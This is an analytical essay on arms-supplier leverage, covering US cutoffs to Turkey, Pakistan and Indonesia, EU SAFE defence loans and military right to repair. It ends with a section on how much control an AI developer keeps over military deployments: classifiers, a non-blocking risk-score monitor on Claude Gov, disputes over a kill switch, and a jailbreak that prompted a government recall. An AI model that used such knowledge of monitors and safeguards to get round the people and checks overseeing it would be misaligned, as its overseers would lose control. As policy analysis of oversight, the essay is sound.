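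The buyers that suffer a cutoff are mostly those that would find it unusually hard to comply, or those that did not believe the threat. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) makes a similar argument about military crises. Challengers consider an opponent's known strength before starting a crisis, so the crises that occur tend to involve challengers with some reason to discount that strength. Comparing outcomes only within crises therefore understates the effect of strength, because it leaves out the challenges that strength deterred.

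Selection can also make suppliers seem to have more leverage than they do. Some of the 60 cautious buyers might have dropped the idea anyway because it was expensive or unpopular at home. Suppliers also choose when to make threats, and one that made them only when it was sure of winning would have a high success rate even if it had little leverage. Britain never threatened to withdraw its technicians from Saudi Arabia, so that case isn't counted as a failed threat.

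Statistical corrections for who receives aid cannot account for threats that nobody recorded. Individual cases can help because they show what the supplier wanted and what the buyer weighed against it.

### Four American cutoffs

| Case | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 1975–78 | Progress towards a settlement in Cyprus | Turkish troops stayed, and Congress lifted the embargo |
| Pakistan, from 1990 | No nuclear explosive device | Pakistan kept its programme and tested weapons in 1998 |
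| Indonesia, September 1999 | End the violence in East Timor or admit peacekeepers | Indonesia agreed to admit peacekeepers within days |
| Turkey, since 2019 | Give up Russian S-400 missiles | Trump says Turkey has agreed, but no transfer had taken place by early December 2026 |

### Turkey and the American bases

Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974, after a coup there backed by Greece's military government, and soon occupied more than a third of the island. The US Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey in February 1975, over President Gerald Ford's objections, and tied its removal to progress on Cyprus.

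The embargo caused a severe shortage of military supplies in Turkey, according to *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), a study of arms dependence by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. But Turkey could retaliate, because American installations on its territory monitored Soviet missile tests and military activity. In July 1975, a day after the House of Representatives refused to ease the embargo, Turkey suspended American operations at the installations but allowed NATO tasks to continue at the Incirlik airfield.

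Congress relaxed the embargo that October and repealed it in 1978, by which time President Jimmy Carter also opposed it. The Americans then resumed work at the bases, while Turkish troops stayed in Cyprus.

Turkey lost a lot from the embargo (L), but it would have lost more by complying (C), since any government in Ankara would have found it very hard to withdraw from Cyprus without a settlement acceptable to the Turkish Cypriots. Turkey could also see that the White House opposed the embargo, so it had good reason to expect p to fall if it held out.

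### Pakistan's F-16s

The Pressler Amendment, a 1985 law, allowed American military aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this while Pakistan was helping the United States arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet Union. Bush withheld the certification in October 1990, more than a year after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. This stopped the aid and the delivery of 28 F-16 fighters, for which Pakistan had already paid a great deal of money.

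Once the Afghan war no longer mattered to Washington, Pakistan had far less to withhold from it than Turkey did, but still refused to give up its nuclear weapons programme. It saw nuclear weapons as protection against India, a much larger neighbour with which it had fought several wars, and no number of F-16s could have replaced them. Pakistan reportedly stopped enriching uranium to weapons grade for part of the 1990s, a real concession but easy to reverse. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, shortly after India did.

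Washington also kept both the aircraft and Pakistan's money for years, and settled Pakistan's claim only in December 1998. A buyer watching this would have estimated q as fairly high, since a supplier that keeps a customer's payment under one law might well find another reason not to deliver.

The Stimson Center finds that Pakistan made narrow tactical concessions to keep its F-16s supplied. Pakistan valued the jets as symbols of national standing as well as for their performance.

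### Indonesia in September 1999

In August 1999 the people of East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975, voted by more than three to one for independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then burned towns, killed many people and drove much of the population from their homes.

On 9 September President Bill Clinton suspended American military ties with Indonesia, and the United States soon halted arms sales. Britain held back deliveries of Hawk jets. The International Monetary Fund, whose loans Indonesia needed after the financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, paused its lending, and the World Bank warned Jakarta that its own support was also at risk. On 12 September President B. J. Habibie agreed to admit an international force, and Australian-led troops landed eight days later.

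This looks like a clear success for pressure, but suspending military ties can hardly have worked by weakening Indonesia's forces. A halt to arms sales takes months or years to ground aircraft, and Habibie gave way after three days. Washington had also restricted training and some weapons for Indonesia since the early 1990s, so the Indonesian army had less left to lose. The financial threat could do harm much sooner, because investors could react at once and Indonesia's economy was already weak. The suspension may still have mattered as a sign that Indonesia's friends had turned against it.

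The demand was also easier to meet than those Turkey and Pakistan had faced. Habibie himself had offered East Timor the vote, and he could present the force as help in restoring order. A UN Security Council delegation was in the region, and Australia had troops ready to go. Many people were working toward the same outcome, so it cannot be credited to the arms suspension alone.

### Turkey and the S-400

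Turkey took delivery of the Russian S-400 air-defence system in 2019, although the United States had warned that Turkey would lose its place in the F-35 programme. American officials feared that a Russian radar operating alongside F-35s could help Russia learn how to detect them. The United States removed Turkey from the programme that July and imposed sanctions in 2020.

Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme was expensive for both sides. *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Turkey had planned to buy as many as 100 of the jets. Its companies made more than 900 components and held an estimated 6 to 7 per cent of the programme's industrial work. They lost billions of dollars in expected orders, and the Pentagon had to find new suppliers. Turkish production contracts were largely finished only in 2022.

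For several years the pressure had only a partial effect. Turkey kept the missiles, but the Stimson Center reported in 2023 that it had not activated them because it feared further sanctions and the loss of American aircraft sales. Turkey also talked about buying Russian Su-35 fighters, which many observers took as a bargaining tactic, while pressing Washington to sell it more F-16s.

In July 2026 President Donald Trump said in Ankara that the United States would lift its sanctions on Turkey and consider selling it the F-35. A law passed by Congress bars any such sale while Turkey has the S-400s (Pamuk and Hayatsever 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). Officials were discussing sending the S-400s to a third country.

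On 1 December Trump said Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400 missiles. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed this, but said the United States would have to verify a transfer before moving towards a sale. Turkey's defence minister reportedly wants the matter settled before the start of 2027. The State Department told Newdick that Turkey's eligibility had not changed. Nobody has announced where the missiles will go. Some reports named the United Arab Emirates, and Saudi Arabia has denied any interest, according to *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (Satam, 2026).

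Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in September that a transfer would also need Moscow's explicit consent. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia open to Türkiye transferring S-400s to friendly country*, he added that the new owner would have to be friendly to Russia and guarantee not to pass the missiles on, a condition meant to keep them out of Ukraine. American arms contracts contain a similar restriction. Turkey, which bought the S-400 partly to depend less on Washington, may now need permission from two suppliers to transfer it.

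If Turkey does hand over the missiles, researchers could reasonably count the case as an American success, though it would have taken more than seven years. Turkey would be giving up less than it would have in 2019, since it has made little use of the system. The reward is also large, but it remains doubtful whether Trump can deliver it. The law requires a certification to Congress and a waiting period before any transfer of F-35s, and Al-Monitor's *Will Democrats block Trump’s push to deliver Turkey F-35s, lift sanctions?* (2026) reports that Democratic control of Congress complicates Turkey's case.

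While Turkey keeps the S-400s, the law rules out a sale, so p is 1 and the offer is worth (1 − q) × L to Ankara. If Turkey thinks there is a 50% chance that Congress will block the aircraft even if the missiles go, q is 0.5 and the offer loses half its value. It would make sense for Ankara to delay transferring the missiles until it has firmer guarantees, and for Washington to withhold those guarantees until they have gone.

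### Why some demands succeeded

Indonesia differed from the other three cases in almost every respect, so comparing it with them cannot show which condition mattered most. Pakistan's history is more useful because American needs changed while the buyer and its nuclear programme stayed the same. The United States kept up military aid in the 1980s, when it needed Pakistan against the Soviet Union, and stopped it in 1990. It resumed large-scale support after the attacks of September 2001, when it needed Pakistan for its war in Afghanistan, although Pakistan had by then openly tested nuclear weapons.

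What a buyer can withhold in return thus seems to affect how long the supplier will keep up a cutoff. Whether the buyer gives in depends more on the size of the demand than on what it can withhold, since Pakistan had little to bargain with in the 1990s and refused anyway. Habibie could accept peacekeepers and Turkey could leave its missiles switched off, but an arms embargo could not get Turkey to withdraw from Cyprus or Pakistan to give up its nuclear weapons.

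The effect of a cutoff also depends on whether the buyer can find another supplier, which can be difficult. The Stimson Center cites David Kinsella's 1998 article *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict* on two of the obstacles. A force whose doctrine and support systems follow those of its old supplier will find another country's equipment hard to absorb, and a country that relied on its supplier's financing may be unable to pay for a replacement. Turkey faces the first obstacle, as the largest foreign operator of the F-16. During the Cold War, Pakistan bought almost nothing from the Soviet Union even when American aid had stopped, and the Chinese weapons it could get were mostly less advanced.

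When allies act together, a buyer has even fewer suppliers to choose from. Several EU countries suspended arms exports to Turkey in 2019 after it attacked Kurdish forces in northern Syria, and NATO members have often aligned their policies in this way. But such unity is hard to maintain for long. Germany resisted an earlier Turkish attempt to buy as many as 40 Typhoon fighters, yet Turkey eventually signed for 20.

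Congress limited what the US president could do when it imposed the Cyprus embargo, wrote the Pressler Amendment and barred the F-35 sale. The president cannot simply waive a legal ban, which makes a threat to cut off supply more credible but also makes the president's promise to restore it less credible.

### Restraint before a cutoff, and flight after one

Some scholars think that counting concessions misses most of the influence a supplier gains from a buyer's dependence. Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, distinguishes bargaining power from structural and hegemonic power. Bargaining power is roughly the ability to win a particular concession. The other two work less directly, shaping the choices open to a client or what it comes to regard as its interests. On this view, a buyer that plans its forces around American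 equipment has already adjusted its conduct without any request from Washington.

Israel's arms exports to China offer some evidence for this, although Washington had to press Israel to stop them. Cato quotes an Israeli official as saying afterward that if the Americans also objected to exports to other countries, "Israel will have no choice but to comply". The official was thinking about American military aid, then about $2 billion a year. Turkey's inactive S-400s also fit the argument. So does its response when American supplies fell, which was usually to turn to other NATO countries and seldom to Washington's rivals.

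The restraint seems narrow, however. The Stimson Center notes that Turkey continued to act against American wishes in Syria and Iraq, deepened its relations with Moscow and obstructed NATO decisions. Dependence affected which weapons Turkey bought and switched on, but it is much harder to see an effect on the wider foreign policy that the arms relationship was supposed to influence.

The opposing argument is that every cutoff leads the buyer to depend less on the supplier, which may leave the supplier with less leverage the next time. The Cyprus embargo prompted Turkey to invest in its own arms industry, and over the following decades the imported share of its defence equipment fell from 70 to 30 per cent. Pakistan turned further towards China.

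The two arguments are compatible, because L can be large today and still shrink after each cutoff. Suppose that L starts at 100, that p − q is 0.7, and that each cutoff leads the buyer to reduce its dependence, and so L, by 30 per cent. At first the supplier can obtain any concession that harms the buyer by less than 70. After two cutoffs L is 49, and the limit is about 34. A supplier that never acts on its threats avoids this decline in L, but buyers stop believing the threats, so p falls instead. Sullivan and her colleagues found roughly this pattern in American military aid.

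How fast a supplier's leverage shrinks varies a great deal. Turkey has had half a century since the Cyprus embargo to reduce its dependence, and it now exports its own weapons. But its domestically designed fighter, the Kaan, still faces engine supply problems, and Turkey is still asking the United States for F-35s.

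## How buyers reduce dependence, and what it costs

Turkey took decades to cut its arms imports after the Cyprus embargo. A buyer can begin to reduce its dependence for much less than it costs to build an arms industry. The table lists the main remedies roughly from cheapest to most expensive, though the order can change. For example, technical data may cost little while several companies are competing for a contract but a great deal once one has won it.

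| Remedy | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger stocks | Parts and munitions, until they run out | Software updates, keys and live services |
| Local repair depot | Overhauls and repairs | New parts, software, keys and live services |
| Technical data and source code | Repairs, software changes and some local manufacture | Parts that need a specialised factory, keys and live services |
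| Licensed production | Whatever the local factory makes | Imported components and the licence itself |
| Second supplier | Part of the force, in every channel | The rest of the force |
| Home-grown design | Most parts, repairs and software | Imported engines and chips, and foreign satellites or intelligence |

### From stocks to home-grown designs

A buyer that stocks parts has to guess which ones it will need. Suppose it holds four each of 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind fails twice a year on average. That is two years' supply on paper. But failures are random, and the chance that a given kind fails five or more times in the first year is

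1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) ≈ 0.053

The buyer would therefore run short of about 53 kinds within a year, and any of them could ground an aircraft.

A local repair depot makes a stock of spares last longer. In the earlier model, 12 critical parts failed each year and ten spares lasted ten months. If the depot could repair nine of those 12 parts each year, the same ten spares would last 40 months.

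Rights to the manufacturer's technical data let a buyer do more of its own repairs and, if they include the source code, change the software. Israel's F-35 terms are the best-known example. The rights help little if the buyer lacks engineers who can use them, and neither drawings nor code can replace a satellite link.

Licensed production places the factory in the buyer's country but usually requires the approval of the supplier's government. In May 2026 Poland's deputy defence minister, Cezary Tomczyk, said that the US State Department had given provisional approval for Polish factories to make missiles for the Patriot air-defence system, according to European Pravda's *US gives provisional approval for Poland to produce Patriot missiles* (2026). Poland would depend less on American production lines, which have many other customers, but Washington could still revoke the approval or withhold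 any components that Poland had to import.

A domestic design removes the foreign licensor, but the buyer has to pay for the development. If a fighter costs €20 billion to develop (an invented figure), development adds €20 million to the price of each aircraft when the maker sells 1,000, which few countries can do, and €100 million when it sells 200.

Countries that try to make more of their own arms have had very different results. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that China's imports of major arms fell by 72 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25 as it made more of its own. South Korea's fell by 54 per cent, partly for the same reason, though the United States supplied 93 per cent of what it still imported. India's fell by only 4 per cent. Its domestic programmes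 often run late, and it has ordered or plans to order up to 140 French combat aircraft.

### The European Union's SAFE loans

The European Union is lending its members money to buy more weapons that Europeans make and control. Its Security Action for Europe (SAFE) programme, set up in May 2025, offers governments up to €150 billion in loans, repayable over as long as 45 years. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025) normally requires a borrower to buy jointly with another member state or with Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Ukraine. Components from outside the EU and these four countries may make up no more than 35 per cent of the estimated cost of a product's components.

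If an air-defence launcher's components cost €10 million, for example, €3.5 million worth can be American. But cost is a poor measure of dependence. A €50,000 American guidance chip would be 0.5 per cent of the total, yet the launcher might be useless without it.

A small component can also matter a great deal under export law. Santopinto (2025) explains in *The Involvement of Third-Country Entities in EU Defence Industrial Policies* that a European manufacturer must ask Washington for permission to export a whole system if it contains certain American components. This can apply even to components that a US-controlled company made in Europe. Washington might also restrict how the system is used in a war. A cost limit alone would let through a weapon that a European factory builds under a foreign company's licence, and such a limit is hard to calculate because parts of a modern weapon may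 cross several borders during production.

SAFE therefore adds a second test for more complex systems. These include air and missile defences, naval equipment, larger drones, transport and refuelling aircraft, space services, electronic warfare and artificial intelligence. The contractor must have design authority, which means it can decide on the design and change it without restrictions from countries or companies outside the EU. It must also have the legal authority to replace or remove any component that carries such restrictions. Ammunition, missiles, artillery and small drones are exempt from the test, and neither list mentions fighter aircraft.

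Santopinto distinguishes design authority from the role of prime contractor, the company that manages a project and delivers the product. A design authority needs both the right and the skill to change the product. A prime contractor may have no right to swap one sensor for another, while a company that owns the intellectual property may have the right but lack the skill.

Suppose Washington stopped exporting a sensor used in a European air-defence system. A manufacturer without design authority might have to halt production until exports resumed. One with design authority could fit a different sensor, but it would first have to find or develop one, adapt the software and test the result, which could take years. The regulation requires only the freedom to make the change, so a manufacturer can comply while still using the American sensor and having no replacement ready.

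The rules for major subcontractors are also fairly lenient. A subcontractor based outside the eligible countries can receive between 15 and 35 per cent of a contract's value if it was already working with the main contractor on the product before the regulation took effect. Otherwise the main contractor must promise to study, within two years, whether it could replace what the subcontractor supplies, but it does not have to make the change. This exception does not waive the design test for complex systems.

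These compromises reflect a disagreement among member states. France wanted strict rules to build up European industry. Other governments have long bought American weapons partly to strengthen the American commitment to defend them, and several still count on that commitment. Strict rules could also delay equipment that armies need soon.

### How SAFE is working in 2026

By 29 October 2026 the EU had approved loan agreements for all 19 participating states and signed 16 of them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine* (2026). It had paid 11 states almost €13.5 billion in advances, which the regulation limits to 15 per cent of a loan. France received its first €2.3 billion, out of an allocation of €15 billion, on 4 December, according to the European Commission's *France receives first €2.3 billion payment under SAFE defence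 instrument* (2026).

It is too early to tell how strictly governments will apply the design test, since most of the money is still to come. Member states are responsible for checking that their contractors qualify, and a government that wants a particular weapon quickly has little reason to look for problems. But the European Commission assesses their plans and can suspend payments.

The design test will not apply to much of the spending. According to GovConExec, Poland planned to spend $12.9 billion, or 28 per cent of its SAFE money, on artillery, which only has to meet the cost limit. Another $12.3 billion was for air defence, drones and anti-drone systems, many of which should be subject to both tests.

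Some governments have borrowed less than expected. Italy hesitated, then cut its request to €8 billion (Kington (2026), *Italy to request EU defense loan after all, but scales back amount*). In October the Commission offered the remaining €21.3 billion in a second round. It urged governments to spend the money on joint projects with Ukraine, which had a €70 billion budget gap, but could not require it, according to Euronews' *Brussels hopes its defence loans may help plug Ukraine’s budget hole* (2026). The Czech Republic has since made a non-binding application for more than €2.32 billion (Singsit (2026), *Czech Republic seeks $2.53bn in EU SAFE loans for defence projects*).

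Countries outside the EU can negotiate access for their companies. Canada secured access in December 2025, as its relations with the Trump administration worsened (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Canada could use EU loans for next-gen warplane, submarine purchases*). Any such agreement must specify how the design test applies to restrictions imposed by other countries, which matters for Canada because its arms industry is closely tied to the American one.

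The law firm CMS (2026) explains that the EU has copied both tests into a smaller grant programme, the €1.5 billion European Defence Industry Programme. In its guide to SAFE, CMS describes the loans as a form of shared strategic responsibility that falls short of full autonomy. A more direct effort may follow, as Onalert's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek summary of a Bloomberg report, says the EU is preparing loans and grants to replace military capabilities that the United States now provides.

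Oscar Angel, a product manager at the American sensor maker Teledyne FLIR, said in NTSA's *Global Defense Market* that European customers were looking for products not subject to American arms-export rules.

### What Europe still imports from America

SIPRI's figures show little sign so far that European countries are moving away from American suppliers. The United States supplied 58 per cent of the major arms that NATO's European members imported in 2021–25, the same share as in 2016–20. Their total imports more than doubled, and so did American deliveries to them. For Europe as a whole, including Ukraine, the American share in 2021–25 was 48 per cent.

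Defense News (2026) reported the 58 per cent as a fall from the 64 per cent SIPRI had given a year earlier for 2020–24. The two periods share four years, so the difference comes mainly from dropping 2020 and adding 2025. It could be the start of a trend, but the arrival of a few large orders can greatly change one year's deliveries.

Deliveries also reflect decisions made years earlier. At the end of 2025, 12 European countries had 466 F-35s on order or selected for purchase. They ordered or selected 39 of these in 2025, the year of the kill-switch dispute.

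Poland has diversified more than most buyers. It got 47 per cent of its arms imports from South Korea and 44 per cent from the United States. The Netherlands got 89 per cent from the United States, and Norway and Italy 93 per cent each. SIPRI counts major weapons, so these figures are a poor guide to dependence on software, satellite services or intelligence. A country may rely on the United States for these even if it buys its tanks elsewhere.

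### Pakistan's Chinese aircraft

Pakistan reduced its dependence on the United States by turning to China, which supplied 80 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports in 2021–25, up from 73 per cent in the previous five years. The two countries developed the JF-17 fighter together, and Pakistan assembles it at home. In 2022 Pakistan began flying the more capable Chinese J-10C. It still needs American support for the F-16s it has kept.

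An American cutoff would now ground a much smaller part of Pakistan's air force than in 1990, but a Chinese cutoff would do far more damage. China has good reasons to keep supplying Pakistan, since both countries see India as a rival and Pakistan buys 61 per cent of China's arms exports. Pakistan has replaced a supplier that cut it off with one whose interests currently match its own, which may be the most a buyer in its position can hope for without building everything itself.

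The JF-17 also depends on a third country, Russia, for its engine. India takes 48 per cent of Russia's arms exports and has an interest in discouraging Russia from supplying Pakistan.

### Indonesia's mixed fleet

Indonesia spread its purchases more widely. In 2003, while American restrictions were still hampering its F-16s, it ordered Sukhoi fighters from Russia. It also flies British Hawks and South Korean T-50s and has ordered 42 French Rafales. In 2021–25 its largest arms suppliers were Italy with 40 per cent, the United States with 16 and France with 14.

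A mixed fleet weakens any one supplier's threat. In the earlier calculation, a buyer that expected to lose 100 from a cutoff gave in to a demand that meant losing 40, because 0.7 × 100 is 70, which is more than 40. If three suppliers each support a third of the force, one of them can threaten a loss of only about 33. The buyer then refuses the same demand, because 0.7 × 33 is about 23, which is less than 40.

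However, a buyer with more suppliers is more likely to be cut off by at least one of them. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of stopping supply over a given period, independently of the others. A buyer with one supplier has a 10 per cent chance of losing its whole force. If three suppliers each support a third of the force, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of losing at least a third rises to 27 per cent. Suppliers also do not always act independently. In September 1999 the United States and Britain took action against Indonesia within days of each other, so Indonesia's British Hawks gave it little protection against US action affecting its American F-16s.

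Running several types is also expensive, because each needs its own instructors, simulators, tools and manuals. In an invented example, each type has a fixed cost of $50 million a year, and each aircraft adds $5 million. A fleet of 60 aircraft then costs $350 million a year if they are all one type and $450 million if there are three types. If the budget stays at $350 million, an air force with three types can run only 40 aircraft. It operates a third fewer aircraft every year to protect itself against a cutoff that would ground the whole fleet but may never happen.

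Spare parts add to the bill. If m parts fail on average while the buyer waits for new ones, a reasonably safe stock is about

m + 2√m

A single fleet in which 36 parts fail during the wait for replacements needs 48 spares. If the fleet is split into three types with 12 failures each, each type needs 19 spares, for a total of 57. The total rises because mechanics can no longer lend parts between squadrons that fly different types, so each type needs its own margin.

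Suppliers can also obstruct diversification by threatening to punish buyers who turn to another supplier. Indonesia signed a contract for 11 Russian Su-35s in 2018 but later abandoned the purchase, after the United States had threatened sanctions against countries that bought Russian weapons.

### The Pentagon and the right to repair

The United States depends on suppliers too, although most of them are American companies subject to its laws. The Pentagon has often bought equipment without the drawings, manuals and diagnostic software needed to repair it. The armed forces then have to wait for the manufacturer's technicians or send the equipment away, as with some F-35 repairs. In July 2026 the Marine Corps' second-in-command told Congress that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" problems, according to *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’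 issues* (Roll Call, 2026).

Supporters of a military right to repair want contractors to provide what the armed forces need to fix their own equipment. In 2025 both the House and the Senate passed versions of the 2026 defence act with such provisions, but Congress removed them from the final act that December. Contractors had favoured an alternative called data as a service, in which the military would pay for access to repair data that the company kept. The company could then withdraw that access, which it could not do with a manual that mechanics already had.

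Lawmakers tried again on 4 June 2026, when the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 defense authorization act. An amendment from Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, was meant to give the Pentagon the technical data it needs to maintain equipment without relying on a contractor's monopoly, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). D'Urso (2026), in *FY27 NDAA Advances with New A-10 Oversight, C-UAS and Right-to-Repair Amendments*, also lists right-to-repair measures among the committee's changes.

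Harrigan's announcement that "We got right to repair done" was premature, because the previous year's provisions got beyond committee and still failed. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has described the 2027 act as almost finished. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that business groups were still lobbying the armed services committees over it in October. It is unclear whether the amendment will become law.

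Jovovic (2026) writes in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* that companies fear losing revenue and control of their intellectual property. The fear is reasonable. A company may have paid for part of the design itself, and a rival with the drawings could make the same parts without that expense. A company may also have accepted a low price for the equipment because it expected to profit from decades of repairs. If it can no longer count on those profits, it will charge more upfront, and some commercial firms may decide not to sell to the Pentagon at all.

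The value of those future repairs can be large. A company that expects to earn $20 million a year from them for 30 years, and discounts future money at 5 per cent a year, would value that income today at

$20 million × (1 − 1.05⁻³⁰)/0.05 ≈ $307 million

The supplier would want roughly that much to give up the work. The Pentagon should pay if doing its own repairs would save more, or if it thinks the extra readiness in a war is worth the difference. This is a good argument for settling the price of the data before choosing a supplier, but a weaker one for leaving the armed forces without the data, because a unit at the front may be unable to reach a contractor at any price.

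The Pentagon has options that most foreign buyers lack. It is the largest customer of many of these companies, and Congress can change the rules they work under. The Pentagon can also use several suppliers, and has signed contracts with more than one AI developer. But a right to repair for the American armed forces would do little for a foreign air force with the same aircraft. The repair data would pass from the company to the US government, and the foreign buyer would still need an American export licence to receive it.

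## What an AI developer can still control after deployment

The Pentagon also buys frontier AI models, the most capable available, from several companies. A developer can influence how an armed force uses its model by accessing the model while it runs, training it before delivery to refuse certain requests, or deciding what goes into the next version. The developer's options depend largely on whose computers the model runs on.

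A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that software uses to turn a user's request, or prompt, into a reply. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. Many developers add classifiers, which are separate programs that examine prompts and replies and can flag or block them. A developer can therefore hand over the weights and keep running the classifiers, or hand over both.

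### Four ways to run a model

When an armed force uses the developer's own online service, its prompts go to computers the developer controls. In a government cloud, a cloud company runs the model in data centres reserved for government customers, and the developer may still operate some of the safeguards. On a classified network, a cloud company or defence contractor runs a copy that the developer delivered earlier. With open weights, the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, and the armed force runs it on its own machines.

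| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can see use | Who can block a request | Who approves updates | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's online service | Developer | Developer, within its privacy terms | Developer, as the request arrives | Developer | Developer, or its government by order |
| Government cloud | Usually the cloud company, on the developer's behalf | Buyer, and the developer if the contract allows | Whoever runs the classifiers | Buyer and cloud company, though the developer may update its own classifiers | Cloud company, developer or buyer, depending on the contract |
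| Copy on a classified network (Claude Gov) | Buyer or its contractor | Buyer and perhaps its contractor, but not the developer | Nobody at the developer, though the model may refuse | Buyer and cloud company, after testing | Buyer, or the company running the computers |
| Open weights | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer, if it adds classifiers | Buyer | Nobody outside, once the buyer has the copy |

The classified row is based on a documented case, and the others describe typical arrangements that a contract can change. The middle two routes overlap because a government cloud can be classified. Supplier leverage depends on who operates each part of the system.

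### A hosted model switched off in one evening

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to disable two of them for every customer on 12 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter arrived at 5.21 pm that day, barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic left its other models running.

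The Commerce Department issued the order under its export-control powers, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The company disagreed that the flaw justified a recall, but complied. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

A European defence ministry using Fable 5 through Anthropic's service would have lost access for 19 days because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. The cutoff would have harmed the ministry without serving as leverage, since nobody was asking it to change anything. But the episode showed that the US government can cut off foreign users of a hosted model within hours, as it can with satellite links, and that the developer may have no say. If the ministry had held its own copy of the weights, the model would have kept running,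 though the government's order might have made further support illegal.

A hosted service also lets the developer see how customers use the model. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. An armed force that accepted such terms would give the developer a month's record of its questions, which could reveal a good deal about the force's plans.

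### Claude Gov on classified networks

Anthropic makes Claude Gov, a separate version of Claude, for American national-security agencies. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, has used it since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. In its March 2026 complaint against the government, Anthropic said that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems.

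The resulting lawsuit has made Claude Gov's set-up unusually well documented. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, sets out the undisputed facts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a prompt or change how the model behaves.

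Anthropic also has a usage policy, which sets contract terms on what customers may not do with its models. The version for the department's platforms was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic cannot enforce the policy by technical means or directly see how the department uses the model.

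If a unit broke the policy, Anthropic would probably have to learn of it from a contractor, an official or a journalist, as Microsoft learned from the press how Unit 8200 was using its cloud. Even a well-informed observer might struggle to say where a breach began. Scientific American describes how Claude, running inside the software of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, might process intelligence and pick out persons of interest without anyone at Anthropic knowing where analysis ended and targeting began.

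### Could Anthropic switch it off?

The department's original case against Anthropic relied heavily on remote access. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the California court that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do so.

Anthropic replied that it had no way to do so. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a sworn statement that once the model was running on the department's systems, the company could not access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. In a parallel case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The company told the court it had no visibility into a deployed model and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

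Ramasamy works for the company whose access was in question, so his statement alone is not conclusive. But the department and its contractors run the systems and could have looked for a connection back to Anthropic, and they submitted no evidence of one. In his next statement, dated 24 March, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off during an operation and discussed the risk from updates instead. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to deployed models was not the department's "true concern".

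This is better evidence than outsiders have about the F-35, whose buyers have little means of checking for a kill switch. In the case of Claude Gov, the party that controlled the machines and had the most reason to find a kill switch stopped arguing that there was one. However, the details of the classified systems remain secret, and a court's finding that nobody rebutted a statement is weaker evidence than a technical inspection.

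Unlike the developer, the company that runs the computers could presumably shut them down or refuse to repair them, even if Anthropic objected. An armed force that has removed the developer's access may therefore still depend on a cloud company to keep the service running. If the military operates the network itself, that dependence is limited to spare hardware and technical help.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

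OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day the administration told agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes more technical control than Anthropic has over Claude Gov. The models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates and classifiers it can update. OpenAI does not supply models for edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

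OpenAI says these arrangements let it check independently that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. It can also end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

The contract language OpenAI has published is less restrictive than this description might suggest. It allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The published clauses do not cover who runs the classifiers or what happens when one flags a prompt. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards but does not say whether the classifiers can block a military request or only record it.

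If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department accepted a developer with more technical influence over its model than the one it was expelling. Michael had objected to Anthropic's written restrictions partly because he thought they gave the company an "operational veto". OpenAI agreed to broader wording but kept control of the safeguards. The department may have cared more about a developer's right to refuse a use than about its technical ability to block one. It may also have expected safeguards tied to existing law and policy to interfere less often.

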